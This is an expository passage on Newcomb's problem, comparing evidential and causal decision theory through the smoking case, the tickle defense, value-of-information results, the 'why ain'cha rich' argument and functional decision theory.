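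The charge is easier to assess in a less exotic case. When evidence linking smoking to cancer emerged in the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that a gene might cause both cancer and the desire to smoke. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* asks what you should do if you believe them. Suppose that smoking is worth 1 to you, cancer is worth −10, and your credence that you will get cancer is 0.8 given that you smoke and 0.2 given that you don't:

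V(smoke) = 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

V(don't smoke) = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−10) = −2

An evidential theorist who calculates in this way should give up smoking. Yet on the tobacco companies' story, you either have the gene or you don't, and abstaining only deprives you of a pleasure. If c is your credence that you will get cancer, smoking has a U of 1 − 10c and not smoking has a U of −10c, so smoking is better by 1 whatever c is.

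Many people inclined to one-box would smoke in this case. To answer Lewis's charge, they need to explain why they treat the two cases differently. The charge is weaker against someone who would act on the evidence in both cases.

Some causal theorists think that Lewis's ban on managing the news is too broad. Gallow (2020), in *The causal decision theorist’s guide to managing the news*, distinguishes the news that you are in a good world from the news that your act would make the world better, and holds that you should ignore only the first. This distinction doesn't help one-boxers, because even if one-boxing indicates that the box contains a million dollars, you would still get $1,000 more by taking both.

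### The tickle defense

Ellery Eells argued that evidential theorists need not manage the news. If the gene works by making people want to smoke, you can notice the desire before you decide. Suppose that noticing it raises your credence in cancer to 0.8. Lighting a cigarette then gives you no further evidence, so your credence stays at 0.8 whether or not you smoke. The V of smoking is still −7, but the V of not smoking is now 0.8 × (−10) = −8, so you should smoke. This argument is called the *tickle defense* because it treats the desire as a kind of tickle you can feel.

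Nozick had seen that his example of the scholarly gene was open to this reply. Eells extended it to Newcomb's problem. The predictor presumably foresees your choice from your beliefs and desires. If you know what these are and how you are reasoning from them, your choice gives you no further evidence about the prediction. Your credence that the million is in the box is then the same given either act, so V is $1,000 higher for two-boxing. If the defense works, it supports taking both boxes, but it also counts against the need for a causal theory.

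Lewis granted that an agent with complete self-knowledge might never face a true Newcomb problem. But many agents know themselves imperfectly, and a theory of rational choice should work for them too. If the predictor relies on a feature of your brain that you can't detect by introspection, you can still learn something new about the box from your choice, and one-boxing will still have a higher V than two-boxing.

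Skyrms gives a different reply in *The Value of Knowledge*. He doubts that deliberation always supplies the information Eells needs, but he asks whether an evidential theorist would want it if it did. Suppose the experimenter offers you a free look inside the opaque box before you choose, and the predictor is just as accurate about people who get this offer. Once you have seen the contents, even an evidential theorist will tell you to take both boxes. So looking indicates that you will two-box, and that the box is probably empty. With a 90% accurate predictor, looking has a V of $101,000, while refusing to look and then one-boxing has a V of $900,000. An evidential theorist should therefore refuse the offer. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a demon who threatens to reveal the contents unless you pay £100,000, and an evidential theorist should pay.

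Skyrms argues that self-knowledge can be unwelcome in the same way. Suppose you have provisionally decided to one-box, but you realize that you will switch to two-boxing if you reflect on this decision. By the evidential theory's own standard, it may be better not to reflect.

### Independent arguments for U

A causal theorist who appeals only to cases like these relies on intuitions that a committed one-boxer may not share. Two recent results start from more general ideas about value and information.

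Bacon (2022) starts from the idea that the expected value of an act should be your best estimate of its actual value. U meets this condition, since the actual value of one-boxing is $1,000,000 if the million is there and $0 if it isn't, and the average of these, weighted by your credence m that the million is there, is $1,000,000m. Bacon shows that in Jeffrey's theory, no quantity can serve as the actual value that expected value estimates.

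To see why, suppose the facts in each possible world fixed a quantity X whose average always equaled the V of one-boxing. Consider the value of X in a world where you two-box and the opaque box is empty.

- If your only other live possibility is a world where you one-box and find the million, the V of one-boxing is $1,000,000, however you divide your credence between the two worlds. So X must be $1,000,000 in the two-boxing world.
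- If your only other live possibility is a world where you one-box and find nothing, the V of one-boxing is $0. So X must be $0 in the same two-boxing world.

It can't be both. An evidential theorist could give up the requirement that X depends only on the facts. Spencer and Wells's e-actual value, for instance, averages out to V, but it varies with the agent's own beliefs about what is evidence for what, which makes it a strange thing to estimate. Still, Bacon's argument depends on a fact about what you would have received from the act you didn't choose, and Horgan can give a backtracking account of that fact. The argument should persuade people who find it natural to think of expected value as an estimate, but it doesn't avoid the dispute over counterfactuals.

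In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that getting free information before you decide never lowers your expected utility. In the earlier example of the three closed boxes, with $9 in the middle one and $10 in one of the other two, you should take the $9 if you can't look inside. If you can look into the left-hand box for free, you can be sure of getting the $10. In general, looking lets you pick the best act for each thing you might learn, whereas without looking you have to pick one act for all of them. Skyrms showed that Good's proof carries over to causal decision theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nielsen's *Only CDT values knowledge* (2024) shows that only causal decision theory respects the value of information.

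The value of free information has no obvious connection to Newcomb's problem, which makes this support seem strong, but the support depends on Good's assumption that looking does not itself change the probabilities of the states. In 1990, Patrick Maher described a case where it does. A predictor has hidden a coin in a black box, heads up if he expected you to look into a separate white box and tails up otherwise. You may look into the white box, though its contents have no bearing on the coin. You can then bet that the coin is heads up, winning 50 cents if you are right and losing $1 if you are wrong.

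Suppose he is 90% reliable and you start with a credence of 0.5 in heads. If you look, your credence in heads rises to 0.9, the bet is worth 35 cents to you, and you will take it. But before you look, the U of taking that bet is 0.5 × $0.50 − 0.5 × $1 = −25 cents. A causal theorist who foresees this should refuse to look, even though looking is free.

So causal theorists also need an exception for cases where looking is itself evidence about the states. Skyrms's free look into the opaque box is such a case for an evidential theorist, who will two-box after looking and one-box otherwise. An evidential theorist can reasonably ask for the same exception.

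Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the principle itself may be false, and that the correct advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question. They think looking is rational only as a way of doing this. If so, there seems to be no reason to look into the opaque box, because you would take both boxes whatever you saw. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, also proposes a replacement for the principle, partly because the original fails under nonclassical decision theories. When Pruss (2026) extended Good's theorem in an April blog post, he assumed that the case was unlike Newcomb's so that he could use evidential decision theory.

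## The reply that the predictor rewards irrationality

One-boxers have an argument that doesn't seem to depend on a theory of expected utility. They ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" If many people play against a predictor who is right 90% of the time, those who take only the opaque box average $900,000, while those who take both average $101,000.

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, call this the best-known argument for evidential decision theory. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out their version in four steps:

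1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing pays more on average than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is true.
3. Therefore, one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. Therefore, causal decision theory commits anyone who faces the problem to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price infer that it is rational to one-box. Two-boxers agree that one-boxers end up richer, but they reject this inference.

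Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that the argument begs the question if it assumes that you should choose the act with the highest average return. That average is V, and causal theorists deny that you should maximize V. He thinks one-boxers do better to argue that their wealth needs explaining and that their choosing more rationally explains it best. Two-boxers then have to find a better explanation.

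### Unequal opportunities

Gibbard and Harper replied in 1978 that if someone is good at predicting behavior and pays well for predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), and added that two-boxers never had a chance to take a million, because "there were no millions to be had" when they chose. He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the money is in the box before anyone acts irrationally.

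Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, objects that the predictor rewards predicted one-boxing, not irrationality as such, and that the two sides disagree about whether one-boxing is irrational. But two-boxers can still explain why one-boxers are richer without calling anyone irrational. They can say that the opaque box is usually full when one-boxers choose.

Wells illustrates this with a case in which an observer fills the opaque box if you appear to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box every month and usually gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000. Blue is much richer only because of the observer's policy, and would have been even richer by taking both boxes. The predictor in Newcomb's problem might similarly use a brain scan to look for a property that most one-boxers have and most two-boxers lack.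 Wells thinks that one-boxers would then owe their wealth to this property, just as Blue's wealth is due to having blue eyes.

A one-boxer can reply that in Wells's case you already know the color of your eyes, so taking one box gives you no evidence about the million, and even an evidential theorist would take both. In Newcomb's problem, though, your choice is evidence about the scan. The example shows that rich people haven't always chosen well, but a one-boxer can still deny that Newcomb's problem is a case of this kind.

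### When both boxes are transparent

Gibbard and Harper also considered a version in which you see what is in the opaque box before you decide whether to take the thousand. As in Skyrms's case of the free look, an evidential theorist will then take both boxes, whatever they contain. The predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty, so evidential theorists usually end up with $1,000, as causal theorists do.

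Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, describes a character called Fred who sees the million and leaves the thousand behind. Both speakers think Fred chose badly, but he is richer than an evidential theorist who found an empty box. If wealth shows that one-boxers are rational in the original problem, it seems to show that Fred is rational too.

Ahmed answers that Fred and the evidential theorist face different choices because they have different evidence. Someone looking at an empty box can't foresee getting a million from either act. In the original problem, nobody can see inside the opaque box, so comparing one-boxers with two-boxers is fair.

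In *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post on Ahmed's 2014 book, Schwarz asks why two people with the same evidence should count as facing the same choice. He thinks they do only if all the relevant facts outside their control are also the same. Someone with a full box and someone with an empty box then face different choices, even if neither can see inside. Among people who face the same choice, two-boxers always get $1,000 more than one-boxers. Schwarz admits he can't justify his standard without begging the question, but he thinks the same is true of Ahmed's.

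Ahmed (2019) also argues, in *Frankfurt Cases and the Newcomb Problem*, that two-boxers can't defend their choice by appealing to opportunities if they accept a common view about free will. The view concerns Frankfurt cases, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which someone makes a decision unaided, but a hidden controller would have stepped in if they had been about to decide otherwise. Many philosophers conclude that this person had no opportunity to do anything else. Two-boxers can keep their defense by saying that the person did have the relevant opportunities, but they then have to reject that conclusion.

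### Rachel and Irene

In James Joyce's 1999 version of Newcomb's problem, a psychologist stops you on Monday on your way to the bank and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he had deposited $1,000,000 in your account if he predicted you would refuse the bill, and nothing if he predicted you would accept it. Irene refuses the bill and has $1,000,000, while Rachel accepts it and has $1,000.

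Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like Irene. Joyce thinks Rachel should say yes, because the psychologist would probably have made her rich if she had been the type of person who refuses the bill. But she can wish this and still think she was right to take the bill. She envies Irene's money, and if she had it, she would still want the extra thousand.

Suppose that a pill would make you refuse the $1,000, and that the psychologist is 90% accurate about people who take it. On Thursday, a causal theorist should be willing to pay up to $799,000 for the pill, because taking it would influence Friday's prediction. On Monday, after the prediction, taking the pill would only lose you $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing itself is irrational. A two-boxer who had warning and did nothing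 may have prepared badly, but that doesn't make it a mistake to take the $1,000 now.

### Lewis's standoff

Lewis asked whether one-boxers had to accept Gibbard and Harper's moral. If a good enough predictor could make irrational people rich whichever theory of rationality was correct, both sides could agree that getting rich doesn't prove a choice was rational. He reluctantly concluded that one-boxers don't have to accept the moral.

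Imagine that the predictor changes sides and announces that he will now leave a million only if he predicts that you will do whatever evidential theory forbids. If the theory forbids neither act, he will leave nothing. You know about this policy and trust his predictions. As before, one-boxing has the higher V only if your credence in the million is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. There are three possibilities for this difference:

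- **The difference is below 0.001.** Evidential theory forbids one-boxing, so the predictor rewards one-boxing. But then the million is almost certain given one-boxing and very unlikely given two-boxing, so the difference is close to 1.
- **The difference is exactly 0.001.** The theory forbids neither act, so the predictor never leaves a million. But then the million is about equally unlikely given either act, and there is no such difference.
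- **The difference is above 0.001.** The theory forbids two-boxing, so the predictor rewards two-boxing. But then the million is more likely given two-boxing.

Each possibility leads to a contradiction, so the predictor can't carry out this policy. Announcing that he will reward an act makes it evidentially rational. He could still reward evidential irrationality by surprise, but two-boxers in Newcomb's problem know what to expect.

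Some people suggested to Lewis that the new problem is possible after all. An evidential theorist could reason that she is certain to do the rational thing, so there is no million for her and she should take both boxes. If she is certain not to one-box, the probability of the million given one-boxing is undefined, and the contradiction disappears. Lewis replied that someone who is still deliberating can't already be certain of what she will do.

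Causal theorists have no similar protection. Two-boxing has a U $1,000 higher than one-boxing however much the predictor offers for one-boxing, so causal theorists can know in advance that he will reward the act they think is irrational. One-boxers may count this against causal theory, but two-boxers can reply that it merely follows from how V and U are defined. Lewis called the dispute a standoff, in which two-boxers can consistently say that the one-boxers' wealth proves nothing and one-boxers can consistently disagree.

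Adam Bales reached a similar verdict in *Richness and rationality* (2018). He concluded that the argument leads to deadlock and that a newer version, by Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden, doesn't break the deadlock.

### Cases where evidential theorists end up poorer

Lewis's proof covers only cases where the predictor announces a large reward for one act. Other philosophers have looked for different cases in which evidential theorists foreseeably do worse.

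Frank Arntzenius proposed a bet on a series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, in which the Yankees win 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. If you hear that you will win, betting on the Red Sox wins you $2 rather than $1. If you hear that you will lose, it loses you $1 rather than $2. An evidential theorist therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses 70 cents per game on average. According to Schwarz, a causal theorist bets on the Yankees and gains 70 cents per game on average.

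Ahmed and Price reply that the example is subtly incoherent and that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of bets. Everyone who hears "you will win" does better by betting on the Red Sox. The causal theorist does better only if you pool the people who hear good news with those who hear bad news.

Wells tried to avoid such disputes by giving everyone the same chance of finding money. In his case, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. You can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. Buying it seems absurd, since you get the same box either way. But a predictor has forecast whether you will buy it and has set a light:

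- If the box contains the check and the predictor expected you to take it for free, the light is on.
- If the box contains the invoice and the predictor expected you to buy it, the light is off.
- Otherwise, the predictor tossed another coin to set the light.

You can look at the light before you choose, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. If the predictor is perfect, the evidential expected utilities after looking are:

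| | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

If the light is on, for example, buying the box would show that the predictor expected you to buy it. When the predictor expects you to buy, the light can be on only if the box contains the check, so you would be sure to gain $3,000.

An evidential theorist, whom Wells calls Eva, will buy the box whatever the light shows. Before looking, she can foresee this and expects to lose $2,000 on average by buying. So she pays $2,000 not to look, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. Casey, a causal theorist, looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. The coin toss is the same for both, so Wells concludes that Eva is poorer because her theory gives bad advice.

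Eva would do as well as Casey if she could commit herself in advance to taking the box for free. Wells replies that Casey can't commit herself either and still makes money.

Ahmed responded in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, which argues that Wells's example can be turned into four decision problems, and that evidential theorists do at least as well as causal theorists in each. He also describes another case in which causal theorists have the same opportunities but end up poorer. Part of his complaint, as Weatherson explains it, is that Eva and Casey start in different positions, because Eva expects to follow evidential theory after looking at the light, while Casey expects to follow causal theory.

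Weatherson thinks this reply proves too much, because in Newcomb's problem, too, one-boxers expect a full box and two-boxers an empty one. If different expectations make a comparison unfair, the original argument is also unfair. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2023) side with Ahmed on this point, although they reject evidential theory. One difference between the cases is that two people could approach Newcomb's problem undecided and with the same credences, while Eva's fee makes sense only because she already expects to buy the box if she looks.

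Weatherson's own example is meant to avoid Ahmed's complaint. You see how a fair coin lands and then say "up" or "down". A demon who hasn't seen the coin hears you and guesses how it landed. The demon has already predicted, almost perfectly, what you would say in each case. You receive:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, you say "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, you say "down" | 0 | 0 |
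| Tails, you say "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, you say "down" | 0 | 44 |

If the coin lands heads, everyone should say "up". Suppose it lands tails. If you are someone who says "up" either way, the demon learns nothing and guesses at random, so you average 34. If you are someone who says "down" after tails, the demon works out how the coin landed and you get 44. An evidential theorist therefore says "down". Over many games, she averages 42, getting 40 after heads and 44 after tails.

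Causal theorists disagree about such cases. On Gallow's version of the theory, you also consider how each answer would do if the demon had predicted the other. "Up" would get 40 and "down" would get 22. The totals are 74 for "up" and 66 for "down", so you should say "up". The demon then always has to guess at random, and you average 220 after heads and 34 after tails, or 127 overall.

Both players say "up" after heads, but one averages 40 and the other 220. The difference comes from what the demon predicted they would say after tails. Two-boxers likewise argue that people in Newcomb's problem can be richer because of a prediction, without having made a better choice.

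Weatherson isn't arguing for Gallow's theory, which does worse than evidential theory in Newcomb's problem. If you replace the 400 with anything below 60, the evidential theorist does better in this game too. Yet that number doesn't affect what you should say after tails, the only point where the theories disagree. Weatherson concludes that evidential theorists can't coherently use average wealth to defend their theory, because they also think you should choose by looking at what follows from your present options.

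### Wealth that a choice creates

Two-boxers may not want to say that rationality has nothing to do with getting rich. The two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue tries to keep a connection by asking how much more money a choice brings than the alternative would have. By that measure two-boxing does better, even though one-boxers end up richer on average. With a 90% accurate predictor, the two boxes hold an average of $901,000 for a one-boxer, who leaves $1,000 of it behind, and an average of $101,000 for a two-boxer, who takes it all.

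She compares this to inherited wealth. You can't tell whether an heir invests wisely from the size of the fortune alone. And if the predictor had paid the million into your bank account the day before, you wouldn't think you had earned it by turning down the thousand.

This way of measuring success can favor the choice that earns less. In another game, envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if a 90% accurate predictor expected you to take Y, and nothing otherwise. People who take Y always get $20, but they would have averaged $90 by taking X, so they waste $70. People who take X average $10 and waste only $10, since they could have had the $20. The two-boxer therefore has to recommend X, although people who take Y get twice as much on average. The one-boxer finds this silly, and the two do not reach agreement. She also thinks that she deserves credit for the million in Newcomb's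 problem, because leaving the thousand behind is evidence that the million is there.

*Two-boxing is irrational* objects to relying on what the alternative would have brought. A one-boxer can say that her aim is to get a million. Someone who has decided to two-box expects only a thousand, so his aim can only be to get more than he *would* have got by one-boxing. The paper holds that such an aim can justify an act only if it leads to a further aim that you can state without a counterfactual. For example, someone who wants to make more than a rival would have made, and believes that the rival would have made $1 million, can aim to make more than $1 million. The paper says a two-boxer has no such further aim. But he seems to have one, because he wants the contents of both boxes. He can state this aim without a counterfactual, and he can't achieve it by taking only one box.

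### Judging the rule instead of the act

Greene thinks the argument from riches suits a third kind of theory better. He compares testing a decision theory to testing a medicine, where you change one thing and see what difference it makes. If you change only the act and hold the prediction fixed, two-boxing pays $1,000 more, whether or not the boxes are transparent. If you change which decision theory a person follows before the predictor examines them, theories that recommend one-boxing do better in both versions. Greene favors the second test because he finds it odd that being rational would hold people back. He calls theories that pass it *success-first* theories.

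Such theories don't recommend managing the news. In the smoking case, neither your choice nor your decision theory affects whether you have the gene, so Greene thinks you should smoke. He also excludes cases in which someone rewards or punishes people simply for holding a theory. If a demon killed causal theorists, that wouldn't count against their theory, just as poisoning patients who took a flu treatment wouldn't count against the treatment. He thinks Newcomb's problem is different because the predictor pays people it expects to one-box, whatever theory leads them to do so.

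It is hard to say exactly what a success-first theory should recommend. David Gauthier proposed that you should carry out a plan if following it was once your best option. But one-boxing is the best plan before the prediction and two-boxing is the best plan after it, so Gauthier needed to say which time matters. Edward McClennen proposed following a plan that you actually resolved on, but this doesn't help people who hear about the predictor only when they have to choose. Christopher Meacham proposed following the strategy you would have chosen before you had any evidence. Greene objects that this strategy depends on how likely you would have thought it, at that point, that the prediction was still to come, and he doubts that there is a definite answer.

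Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tried to avoid the problem of timing with *functional decision theory*. They hold that you should ask what would happen if your decision procedure gave a different answer. If the predictor simulated that procedure, a different answer from you would mean a different answer in the simulation, and so a different prediction. In a passage quoted by Greene, they say that followers of their theory "simply act as they would have ideally pre-committed to act". Such followers one-box even when both boxes are transparent, and they usually find the million.

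A causal theorist can agree that this is a profitable procedure to have and still deny that you should follow it on every occasion. Weatherson thinks theories of this kind have particular trouble when a usually reliable predictor is known to have made a mistake. Suppose both boxes are transparent and someone who always one-boxes finds the large box empty. If she sticks to her rule, she leaves with nothing. A defender of the rule could answer that if she were willing to make an exception, the predictor could leave the large box empty and correctly predict that she would take both. That is a good reason to become someone who never makes exceptions, but she already is one, the box is empty anyway, and she can still take the thousand dollars.
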